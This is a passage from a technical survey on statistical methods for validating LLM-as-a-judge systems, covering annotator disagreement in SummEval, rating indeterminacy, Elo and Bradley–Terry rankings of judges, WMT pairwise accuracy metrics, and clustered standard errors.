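An automated judge can agree well with one panel of annotators and hardly at all with another. Narayanan had a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters rate all 1,600 SummEval summaries. Averaged over the four qualities, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' mean ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

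Across six model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. Random error by the crowdworkers doesn't explain the gap, because one crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the mean of the other four, compared with 0.76 for an expert and the other two experts. Nor does a weak judge, because the experts' mean ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model did. The usual corrections for annotator noise wouldn't reveal the problem, since both panels' averages are reliable.

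The panels also differ in which summaries they rate highly. The system that wrote a summary explains 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' average ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The source article explains 11% to 16% of the crowdworkers' variance, so Narayanan concludes that their ratings vary mainly by article. But about 83% of the variance in the crowdworkers' averages is reliable, far more than system and article explain, so most of what they agree on must concern individual summaries.

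It is unclear what that could be. Summary length doesn't explain it, nor does a general impression of quality that the experts share. The experts' second round seems unlikely to have removed nearly all correlation with another panel. Attaching the crowdworkers' ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article would produce a similar result. The reported checks wouldn't detect that error, because it would leave agreement within each panel unchanged. Narayanan doesn't identify a cause and warns against concluding that the crowdworkers did poor work.

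A win rate describes a judge's performance against a particular panel. The experts' ratings clearly separate the smallest Qwen model from the largest, but the crowdworkers' ratings barely do (0.03 and 0.04). Combining the panels would hide this difference and give the five crowdworkers more influence than the three experts. Researchers should name the panel whenever they report that one judge is closer to human ratings than another, and report each panel separately if they have more than one. Existing data rarely allow separate reporting. Of 13 resources that Narayanan examined, only SummEval made it possible for individual items.

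### Questions with more than one acceptable answer

A single annotator's answer can also hide disagreement. An annotator who thinks a comment could reasonably count as either toxic or harmless must still choose one if the form offers only "yes" and "no". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people and judges make this choice differently.

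For example, suppose a dataset has 30 comments that are clearly toxic, 30 that are clearly harmless and 40 that could acceptably be labeled either way. When people have to choose one label, they call all 40 harmless. Judge A labels every clear comment correctly but calls the 40 toxic. Judge B calls the 40 harmless but misses half of the clearly toxic comments.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
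| Matches the forced human answer | 60 | 85 |
| Gives an acceptable answer | 100 | 85 |
| Head-to-head wins, forced answers | 15 | 40 |
| Head-to-head wins, acceptable answers | 15 | 0 |

Holding out an annotator wouldn't help here, because all the annotators chose in the same way.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people for their "response set", meaning every answer they consider reasonable. They describe how forced answers arise with

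$$O_i = F_i E_i\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ gives the shares of people who would hold each response set after careful thought, $E_i$ adds careless errors, and $F_i$ describes how people choose one answer from a set. $O_i$ is the resulting distribution of forced answers. They prove that even without errors, $\theta_i$ can't be recovered from $O_i$ if the form has fewer options than there are possible response sets. Adding "maybe" to a yes/no question solves this, provided that annotators always choose it when both answers are reasonable.

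In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option worked as well for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. Careless errors usually mattered less than forced choices, because errors affect only the human labels, which are the same for every judge, while each judge can choose between acceptable answers in its own way.

Guerdan and colleagues also tested five models as judges on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. They measured how often each judge made the same decision as people about whether to allow a comment. Because the data contained only forced answers, they had to assume what share of the people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that answer. The best judge depended on this assumption. Choosing the judge that agreed most often with the majority label always led to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best choice if the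 share was 20% or less. At 30%, Claude matched people's decisions on only 55% of comments, while Mistral Small matched them on 84%.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen with forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. Typical losses were smaller, but a loss this large is enough to justify asking for response sets on at least part of the data. A head-to-head comparison can then use the share of annotators who accept each judge's label as the alignment score.

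### Giving minority views more weight

ρ is a poor measure of whether a judge represents minority views, since a judge that always sides with the majority has a perfect score. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this matters for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, where a single annotator from an affected group may notice something that the others miss. They call for new methods that test whether a judge can represent a range of opinions, and meanwhile suggest three changes to the alt-test.

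Giving more weight to items that a single annotator flagged is one suggestion for protecting minority views, but by itself it can increase the reward for ignoring them. Suppose one of three annotators calls a post offensive and the other two don't. As in the earlier four-item example, a judge that sides with the dissenter only ties with the annotators, while a judge that sides with the majority also beats the dissenter, so giving the item more weight widens the gap between the two judges.

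Giving annotators from a minority group a higher quality weight works better. As in the earlier example of the dermatologist and the two interns, a weight of 2 for the annotator who flagged the post lets the judge that calls it offensive beat the other two annotators. The judge that calls it harmless still has one win and two ties. But larger panels need a larger weight. With one flag among five annotators, the weight must be above 3 before the judge that agrees with the flag beats any of the others. The weight also applies to everything that annotator labels, including careless mistakes, and it treats one person's labels as the view of a whole group.

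The remaining suggestion is to make matching an "offensive" label count for more in the alignment score than matching a "harmless" one. If it counts double, this post gets the same result as with an annotator weight of 2. This is the best option if missing an offensive post is known to be worse than flagging a harmless one, but it doesn't distinguish a thoughtful minority view from a careless flag. Researchers should set the weight in advance, as with the cost allowance.

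To choose between judges, it seems simpler and more informative to calculate a separate win rate for each group of annotators. If one judge is closer to most annotators and the other is closer to the people targeted by hate speech, readers can see the conflict and decide which result matters more. This requires enough annotators in each group.

### Weak annotators

Weak annotators can hide much of a judge's shortfall on yes/no questions, as in the earlier example with many categories. For three annotators with accuracy $a_h$ and a judge with accuracy $a_f$, all making independent mistakes, the difference between losses and wins is

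$$l_j - w_j = (a_h - a_f)(2a_h - 1)$$

A judge that answers by coin toss trails by 0.32 when the annotators are right 90% of the time, and it fails even with an allowance of 0.2. When the annotators are right 60% of the time, it trails by only 0.02, and with 400 items it would usually pass even with an allowance of 0.1. AltRA-Test has a similar weakness when annotators barely agree.

Calderon and colleagues advise reporting inter-annotator agreement. Doing so would reveal the problem in this example, since the weak annotators' kappa would be only about 0.04 if the two answers were equally common. But high agreement doesn't prove that annotators are suitable, because they may misunderstand the task in the same way.

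Low agreement doesn't prove that the annotators are unsuitable. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students rated a model's analyses of human rights cases. Their alpha for the thoroughness of each step was only 0.09, yet their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Almost all the ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little variation for alpha to measure.

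Three AI judges agreed with each other much more (alpha of 0.41), but their correlations with the students' average were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. That conclusion might change if students were measured the same way. If the correlation between two students were also 0.09, a fourth student's correlation with the average of the three would be only about 0.14, lower than any judge's. The true figure may be higher, because alpha also counts differences in strictness, which correlation ignores. Comparing each student with the average of the other two would give a fairer baseline without any new ratings.

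## Ranking many judges with ratings and with pairs of systems

A head-to-head win rate compares only two judges, and a field of 21 judges has 210 pairs. One way to rank them all is to treat each item as a match between judges and give every judge a rating, as chess federations do for players. Another is to measure how often each judge puts two systems, such as two chatbots or two translation programs, in the same order as people do. A judge can do well by one method and badly by the other.

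### Ratings from matches

The Bradley–Terry model gives each judge $i$ a positive strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

Elo ratings put the strengths on a more convenient scale, $R_i = 400\log_{10}\theta_i + R_0$, where $R_0$ is an arbitrary starting point. The expected score of judge A against judge B is then

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

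A lead of 92 points gives an expected score of 0.63, 200 points gives 0.76, and 400 points gives 0.91. A tie normally counts as half a win, so a score of 0.63 could mean 63 wins and 37 losses, or 26 wins and 74 ties.

On human-labelled items, the judge whose label is closer to the annotators' labels wins the match. The program fits the judges' strengths so that each judge's expected number of wins equals its actual number. So if every judge labelled every item, the ratings rank the judges by their average head-to-head win rate, with half credit for ties. When labels are only right or wrong, this ranking is the same as ranking by accuracy. Ratings are mainly useful when judges have labelled different items or faced different opponents, because the model accounts for the strength of each judge's opponents.

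Ties also affect the size of the gaps. A judge with 10 wins, 90 ties and no losses against a rival leads by 35 points if ties earn half credit, but by an infinite margin if the program drops the ties.

### What a single rating hides

In the three-judge cycle described earlier, each judge beats one rival on two thirds of the items and loses to the other on two thirds. All three have the same number of wins, so they get equal ratings, and the model wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair.

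Ratings can also mislead when there is no cycle. Suppose judge A is closer to people than judge B on 60% of items and closer than judge C on 60%, while B is closer than C on 90%. A beats both other judges, but B has the higher average win rate, 0.65 to 0.60, and its rating is about 25 points above A's. The model predicts that B beats A on 54% of items, but the actual figure is 40%. If C were removed, A would be rated above B.

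The relative ranking of two judges can depend on which other judges are included. Anyone choosing between the top two should look at their direct comparison. A leaderboard that publishes ratings could easily also publish the table of win rates.

### RankJudge

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks 21 judges using Bradley–Terry ratings. Each item is a pair of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same machine learning, biomedicine or finance document. GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations and was instructed to put one flaw into one turn of one of them. The seven kinds of flaw include contradicting an earlier answer, inventing an answer that isn't in the document, and refusing a question that the document answers.

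RankJudge's correct answers come from planted flaws, not human labels. It therefore measures how often a judge finds a planted flaw, which may differ from how often the judge agrees with people. A judge wins only if it names the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the kind of flaw, and otherwise it loses.

Each match is between a judge and an item, not between two judges. The item wins when the judge gets it wrong, so items have ratings too. No match can end in a tie. Tang and colleagues also tried a version in which judges scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10, and equal scores counted as half a win.

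A gap between two judges still has a simple meaning. If A and B face an item of strength $\theta_q$ and their mistakes are otherwise independent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{only A is right})}{P(\text{only B is right})} = \frac{\theta_A\,\theta_q}{\theta_B\,\theta_q} = \frac{\theta_A}{\theta_B}$$

The item's difficulty cancels out, so a rating lead of 92 points means that A should be the one that is right on 63% of the discordant items. The lead in accuracy still depends on difficulty. On an item that B gets right half of the time, A would be right 63% of the time, a lead of 13 percentage points. On an item that B gets right 89% of the time, A would be right about 93% of the time, a lead of about 4 points.

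Some of the ratings, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

| Judge | Rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 ± 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 ± 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1724 ± 49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1713 ± 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 ± 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 ± 43 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 ± 45 |

The top two judges' intervals overlap, so the gap between them is uncertain. If the two errors were independent, the gap would be 92 ± 103, but they aren't quite independent because the judges answered the same items.

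GPT-5.5's second place is also doubtful because the model wrote and checked the items itself. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times, and the order of the 19 judges that had written neither set hardly changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.98). The ranking is therefore fairly trustworthy if one ignores the model that wrote the items.

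The built-in answers aren't perfect either. Of 1,200 generated pairs, 821 passed the automatic checks, and 118 of those were dropped because every judge gave the same result. Tang and colleagues checked 120 of the remaining 703 by hand and removed 17 as ambiguous or wrong. They call the noise low, but this is 14% of the sample. At that rate, the unchecked pairs would contain about 80 more. They then removed the hardest 5%, where most of the bad pairs seem to be, but this was only 34 pairs. About 50 of the final 652 pairs probably still have a doubtful answer.

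These errors don't seem to affect the order much, because putting the hardest items back left the ranking almost unchanged. The ranking also held up well with missing data, since a ranking computed from only a random 10% of the results still had a Spearman correlation above 0.95 with the full one. In the full data every judge answered every item, so ranking the judges by accuracy would have given the same order.

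### Leaderboards where people vote

A few websites have let people vote on judges directly. Atla, a company that trains automated judges, announced one called *Judge Arena* in November 2024. A user wrote the grading instructions and supplied a text, and two anonymous models each graded it. The user then voted for the better evaluation or declared a tie. Atla has since ended the voting and shows only the final rankings.

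Judge Arena updated its ratings after every vote. In the usual formula,

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Judges started at 1200, and $K$ was 32, so a win over an equally rated judge was worth 16 points. A $K$ this large makes the ratings respond quickly but never settle down. Even after thousands of votes, a judge of constant quality would have a rating that moves around with a standard deviation of about 50 points. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once avoids this problem.

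Qualifire's *AI Evaluators Arena* holds similar blind votes on tasks such as checking whether a text supports a claim. Its leaderboard gives Llama 4 Scout a rating of 1725, with 40 wins and 28 losses, but lists only 44 evaluations, fewer than the 68 wins and losses combined. Even if the 68 results are right, a judge no better than its opponents would get a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time.

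Voters also see both evaluations before deciding, so a judge can win with a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict. This can't happen when annotators label items without seeing any judge's answer, so the votes measure something different from closeness to human labels. Qualifire also provides for separate tables of F1 and balanced accuracy on benchmark datasets, which are better evidence of whether the verdicts are correct.

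### Pairwise accuracy over systems

Researchers often use a judge to find out which of two systems is better, and don't care much about any single item. Kocmi and colleagues argued in 2021 that a judge for this purpose should be tested on exactly that decision. Their measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of pairs of systems that the judge orders as people do:

$$PA = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} a_{ij}$$

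Here $N$ is the number of systems, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge and the people prefer the same system and 0 otherwise. The preferred system is the one with the higher average score over all the items. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is Kendall's correlation on a different scale, since $\tau = 2PA - 1$.

WMT, the machine translation conference, used Spearman's correlation, then Pearson's, and then pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023. One very bad translation system can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the judge can't distinguish the other systems. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem, but it treats a tiny difference between two systems the same as a huge one.

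### Soft pairwise accuracy

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed a version that also compares how confident the two orderings are:

$$SPA = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Bigl(1-\bigl|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\bigr|\Bigr)$$

The p-value $p^h_{ij}$ comes from a one-sided test of whether system $i$ is better than system $j$ according to people, and $p^m_{ij}$ comes from the same test on the judge's scores. Each p-value is near 0 if system $i$ is clearly ahead, near 0.5 if the scores don't separate the two systems, and near 1 if system $j$ is clearly ahead.

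The test randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores on each passage, then recalculates the average difference over all passages. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which system $i$ leads by at least as much as it does in the real data.

Suppose people score two translation systems on five passages. System 1 leads by 3, 1, 2 and 2 points on four of them and trails by 1 on the fifth, for a total lead of 7. There are 32 ways to keep or swap the two systems' scores on each passage, and 3 of them give system 1 a lead of at least 7, so $p^h$ is 3/32, or 0.09. In the judge's scores, system 1 leads by 2, 1 and 1 points on three passages and trails by 1 on the other two, for a total lead of 2. Twelve of the 32 ways give at least that, so $p^m$ is 12/32, or 0.38. Both sets of scores favor system 1, so pairwise accuracy gives this pair full credit. Soft pairwise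 accuracy gives it 1 − |3/32 − 12/32| = 0.72, because the judge's scores separate the systems less clearly than the people's do.

The next table shows the credit for other p-values. People prefer system 1 in both of the last two columns, but they are confident only in the first of these.

| Judge's p-value | Pairwise accuracy | Soft, people's p = 0.05 | Soft, people's p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
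| 0.04 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The middle two judges have almost the same, very small amount of evidence. Pairwise accuracy gives one full credit and the other none. The soft version is clearly better because it gives them similar credit.

The scores in the last column are harder to defend. A judge that confidently picks the system people slightly prefer gets 0.59, while a judge that leans towards the other system gets 0.85. This is reasonable if the two systems are equally good. But a p-value also depends on the number of passages and the noise in the scores. If the systems do differ and people rated too few passages to show it, soft pairwise accuracy penalises the judge for being less noisy than the people.

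### Stability and the number of distinguishable judges

Thompson and colleagues compared the two measures on six datasets from the WMT competitions of 2022 and 2023, each with 12 to 15 translation systems and 20 to 25 automated judges, which the field calls metrics. They removed translation systems at random and checked how much each measure's ranking of the metrics changed. The soft version's ranking was more stable on all six datasets. When they instead reduced the number of passages, the soft version also gave narrower confidence intervals for the two strong metrics they examined.

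Pairwise accuracy also tends to produce ties between metrics. With 14 systems there are 91 pairs, so only 92 scores are possible, and most metrics fall in a narrow part of that range. On the English–German data from 2022, 21 metrics received only 11 different scores, and five of them had the same score. Soft pairwise accuracy gave every metric a different score. It also found a significant difference in 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics, compared with 108 for pairwise accuracy. Across all six datasets, it found an average of 31% more significant differences than pairwise accuracy did.

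These results show that the soft version is more precise, but not that its rankings are more correct. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics. A measure that consistently rewarded the wrong quality would also be stable and find many significant differences. The two measures gave similar scores, though, so anyone who accepts pairwise accuracy has little reason to avoid the soft version.

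### WMT in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition repeated the comparison on newer data. Lavie and colleagues found that switching from soft to ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the scores but cut the number of statistically distinct groups of metrics from 20 to 10. The table gives some of their results, averaged over 14 language pairs. The last column is the calibrated accuracy described earlier, which measures whether a metric puts two translations of the same passage in the right order.

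| Metric | Whole systems (soft pairwise accuracy) | Single translations (calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| HW-TSC | 0.557 | 0.490 |
| Blind metric (original text only) | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 and HW-TSC did equally well on single translations, but GPT-4.1 was the best metric for comparing whole systems, while HW-TSC was barely better than the blind metric. Claude 4 was also far better than HW-TSC at comparing systems, despite being far worse on single translations.

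WMT set three main tasks for 2026: finding errors, scoring translations, and identifying translations without errors. In the first task, participants mark each error as minor or major. Unless they opt out, WMT also enters them in the scoring task by converting their marks into a score of 100 minus 2.5 points for each minor error and 10 for each major one. Every translation without a marked error therefore scores 100. Such coarse scores will often tie on single translations, but averages over many passages should still separate the systems, so the conversion probably works better for comparing systems than for comparing single translations.

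The reference translations have changed too. WMT planned to produce them by correcting machine translations or generating them automatically, instead of having people translate from scratch. A corrected machine translation is likely to resemble the output of the system it came from, so metrics such as chrF, which reward overlap with the reference, could favour that system.

### Why single items and whole systems give different answers

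Errors on single items matter for a system ranking only if they favour one system over another. Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B on 60 of 100 prompts. One judge gives the wrong verdict on 35% of prompts, regardless of which chatbot people preferred. It picks A on about 53 prompts and gets the order right. Another judge is wrong on only 15 prompts, all of them prompts where people preferred A. It picks A on 45 prompts and gets the order wrong.

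More prompts help only the first judge. It needs about 750 of them for a 95% chance of putting A ahead, whereas more prompts make the second judge more likely to rank the two systems in the wrong order. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) make this argument against testing judges on items without regard to which system produced them.

The 2025 WMT data contain a likely example, since some translation systems had been tuned to score well on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues recalculated the results on a selection of systems to correct for this, HW-TSC's score rose from 0.557 to 0.652 and COMET-22's from 0.709 to 0.770. TASER-Ref, which uses a reasoning model and had nearly matched GPT-4.1, stayed at about 0.84. The metrics that improved had presumably been overrating the tuned systems.

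Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested newer judges at both levels on the same human votes. Five judges evaluated 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, written by nine chatbots:

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Kendall correlation of the rankings | Pairs of chatbots in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
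| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 of 36 |

A kappa of 0.30 was enough for an almost perfect ranking. The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim left out the votes for a tie, so a judge that declares a tie is always marked wrong, and partly because a single human vote is a noisy standard. On 23 pairs of chatbots where people had a fairly clear preference, Flash-Lite and Haiku each recovered the human order reliably from 25 verdicts on 22 pairs. Recovering it from human votes took at least 50 votes on eight of the pairs.

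GPT-6 Luna failed to recover the human order on 16 of those 23 pairs with up to 100 verdicts per pair. It favoured Anthropic's chatbots much more than the human voters did, and more verdicts wouldn't remove that bias. But with only nine chatbots, random disagreement at Luna's rate could also have produced such a poor ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't show that Luna was biased.

In this study, kappa and the rank correlation put the judges in the same order, so the two levels don't always conflict. They do seem to conflict in *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a software package for comparing language models. Among three Qwen3.5 judges, kappa with human votes rose with model size, from 0.12 to 0.15, but the smallest model had the highest Spearman correlation with the human ranking of 20 chatbots, 0.75 compared with 0.69 for the largest. The 95% intervals for those correlations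 are 0.41 to 0.93 and 0.29 to 0.92, so the reversal could easily be chance. More items per chatbot wouldn't narrow these intervals much, because the number of chatbots limits the precision of a rank correlation.

Good agreement on single items can also mislead when it is measured across different prompts. If a judge gives high scores to every answer to an easy question and low scores to every answer to a hard one, its scores will correlate with people's even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same question is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes this problem in judges that pick the best of several answers. WMT avoids it by comparing only translations of the same passage, and researchers who need a judge to choose between answers should test it the same way.

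## Dependence among items, annotators and judges

The p-values and sample sizes in earlier sections mostly treat each item as independent evidence. But SummEval's 1,600 summaries come from only 100 articles. If one judge handles an article better than its rival does, it will probably win on several of that article's 16 summaries, and those wins partly count the same evidence more than once. Items can also share a summarisation system or an annotator, and judges can make the same mistakes.

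### The design effect

Let $g_i$ be 1 if judge A is closer to the annotators than judge B on item $i$, 0 for a tie and −1 if B is closer. The mean of these values is A's lead, $W_{AB}-W_{BA}$. Suppose the items come in clusters of $k$, and any two values in the same cluster have correlation $r$. If each value has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of a cluster has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)r\bigr]$$

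Survey statisticians call the term in square brackets the design effect. It is 1 if the items in a cluster are unrelated, and $k$ if they all give the same result. With 16 summaries per article and $r$ = 0.2, it is 4, so the 1,600 summaries provide as much evidence as 400 independent ones. The correct confidence interval is therefore twice as wide as one that treats all 1,600 as independent.

Labeling more summaries of the same articles adds little information. With $r$ = 0.2, 100 articles can't provide more information than 100/0.2 = 500 independent items, no matter how many summaries of each article people label. One summary from each of 400 articles would be as informative as all 1,600.

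The relevant $r$ is the correlation among the win/loss outcomes, not among the ratings. An article that is hard for both judges lowers both their scores on all its summaries, but this effect largely cancels when we compare the judges.

The correlation between items from the same source varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small model on maths problems generated from templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates. In the second case, 95% intervals that ignored the templates were about as narrow as in the first, so only 51% of them contained the true score. The correlation was about 0.74 within a template, but typically below 0.04 among programming tasks from the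 same software repository.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors with and without clustering on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the unclustered one, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on a maths benchmark that repeats each question in ten languages, and 1.10 on a reading test with three or four questions per passage. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no effect from clustering in Chatbot Arena votes, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice.

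In SummEval, items are also grouped by summarisation system. If judge B penalises the style of one system, that affects all 100 summaries the system produced. With groups this large, even a within-system correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of almost 6.

### What the alt-test allows for

The alt-test's Benjamini–Yekutieli correction remains valid when the tests against different annotators are dependent, but it does not account for dependence among items. The p-values it adjusts come from t-tests that divide by $\sqrt{n_j}$ as if the items were independent, and no later correction can fix the errors in those p-values when the items are dependent.

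With a design effect of 4, the t-statistic is twice as large as it should be. A judge that trails an annotator by exactly the cost allowance would then pass a test at the 5% level about 21% of the time instead of 5%. AltRA-Test's bootstrap draws single items, so it has the same weakness.

Calderon and colleagues count SummEval as 6,400 items because they treat the four quality ratings of each summary as separate items. Each article's cluster therefore has 64 rows. If $r$ were 0.2 for every pair of rows in a cluster, the 6,400 rows would be equivalent to about 470 independent items, only slightly more than the 400 from a single quality.

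Accounting for clustering could overturn only the close verdicts. On the consistency ratings, for example, Mistral-v3 passed because it trailed a typical expert by about 0.12, within the allowance of 0.2. Its t-statistic was roughly −9, and even if clustering halved that, Mistral-v3 would still pass easily.

### Resampling articles and clustering the standard error

A cluster bootstrap fixes the problem by resampling whole articles:

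1. Draw 100 articles at random, with replacement.
2. For each article drawn, take all 16 summaries, with both judges' labels and every human label.
3. Calculate A's lead on this sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

The same steps work for ρ, kappa or a correlation, which have no simple formula for a clustered standard error. Narayanan used this method for the gap between the judge's correlations with experts and with crowdworkers. On coherence, the gap was 0.54, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.60. SummEval's article identifier is the right key here, although it causes trouble when a program uses it as a key for summaries.

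For a plain average such as A's lead, there is a formula. Miller's clustered standard error for paired differences can be written as

$$SE = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(g_i-\bar g)\Bigr)^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the clusters and $\bar g$ is the mean of all $n$ values. The formula adds up the deviations within each article before squaring them. If an article's summaries all favour A, their deviations accumulate and the standard error grows. If they point in different directions, they cancel. For example, suppose four articles have two summaries each, with results (1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1). The usual formula, also dividing by $n$, gives a standard error of 0.29, and the clustered one gives 0.41. The second is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$, as it should be when eight rows contain only four separate results.

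To fix the alt-test, a researcher can replace $s_j/\sqrt{n_j}$ with this standard error for each annotator and then apply the multiple-testing correction as usual. The Python library *evalci* (2026) is designed for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's experiments, a cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. They contained it 53% of the time with two software repositories and never with one, since there was nothing to resample.

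A partial remedy is to enlarge the standard error slightly and use a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of clusters. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested 25 judges from eight vendors, does this with vendors as the clusters. With eight clusters, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. More elaborate corrections exist, but they still rely on the few clusters in the sample.

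Qiu instead estimates $r$ from earlier data and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage for accuracy to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples, even with a single repository. The earlier data must resemble the new data. For example, a researcher with labels for only five articles could estimate $r$ from a larger collection of similar articles.

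### When systems and annotators vary too

Resampling articles estimates how results would vary with new articles but the same 16 systems. If the judge will later score new systems, the 16 systems are a sample too. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, compared resampling only articles with resampling both articles and systems, on SummEval and two other collections. They split the systems and articles in half, calculated a 95% interval for an automatic metric's correlation with human judgments on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. On SummEval, the intervals contained it 70% to 73% of the time when only articles were resampled, and between 93% and 98% when both were.

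A 95% target seems too demanding because the correlation on the second half has its own sampling error. A correct interval for the true correlation would contain the second-half correlation only about 83% of the time. Resampling only articles clearly gave intervals that were too narrow. Resampling both gives intervals that are probably wider than necessary, but this is safer than making them too narrow.

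Annotators raise the same issue. Let $g_{ij}$ show which judge is closer to annotator $j$'s own rating of item $i$. A model with both item and annotator effects is

$$g_{ij} = \mu + u_{c(i)} + v_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is A's average lead, $u$ is the effect of the article, $v$ of the individual summary and $b$ of the annotator, and $e$ is what remains. If $m$ annotators each rate all $n$ summaries of $C$ articles, the estimate of $\mu$ has variance

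$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

Adding more summaries doesn't reduce the third term. If A's lead varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 5 points, a panel of three estimates A's lead in the wider population of annotators with a standard error of at least 2.9 points.

Such a model suits data like that of *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where 288 readers each judged 10 of 50 pairs. It is of little use for SummEval's three experts or BenGER's five reviewers, because panels that small give almost no information about how much annotators vary. In those cases, it is better to report the lead for each annotator and limit the conclusion to that panel.

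| Design | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Many source texts, several items from each | Clustered standard error, or resampling whole texts |
| The same, but the measure is a correlation, kappa or alpha | Resampling whole texts |
| A grid of texts and systems, with conclusions about new systems | Resampling both texts and systems |
| Many annotators, each labelling a few shared items | Model with item and annotator effects |
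| Fewer than about ten source texts | Design effect estimated from earlier data |

### Judges that make the same mistakes

When we compare two judges, shared mistakes are helpful. If $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of their accuracies and $q$ is the correlation between their errors, the difference in accuracy has the standard error

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,q\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If two judges are each right on about 80% of 400 independent items, each accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 2.8 points if their mistakes are unrelated, but 1.9 points if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.56. That correlation also reduces the share of items on which exactly one judge is right from 32% to 14%, so fewer items add noise to McNemar's test.

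When we want several judges to confirm one another, the same correlation is harmful. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the design effect to a panel of nine models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth

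$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. An endless supply of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine gave the same answer, 9% of those answers were wrong.

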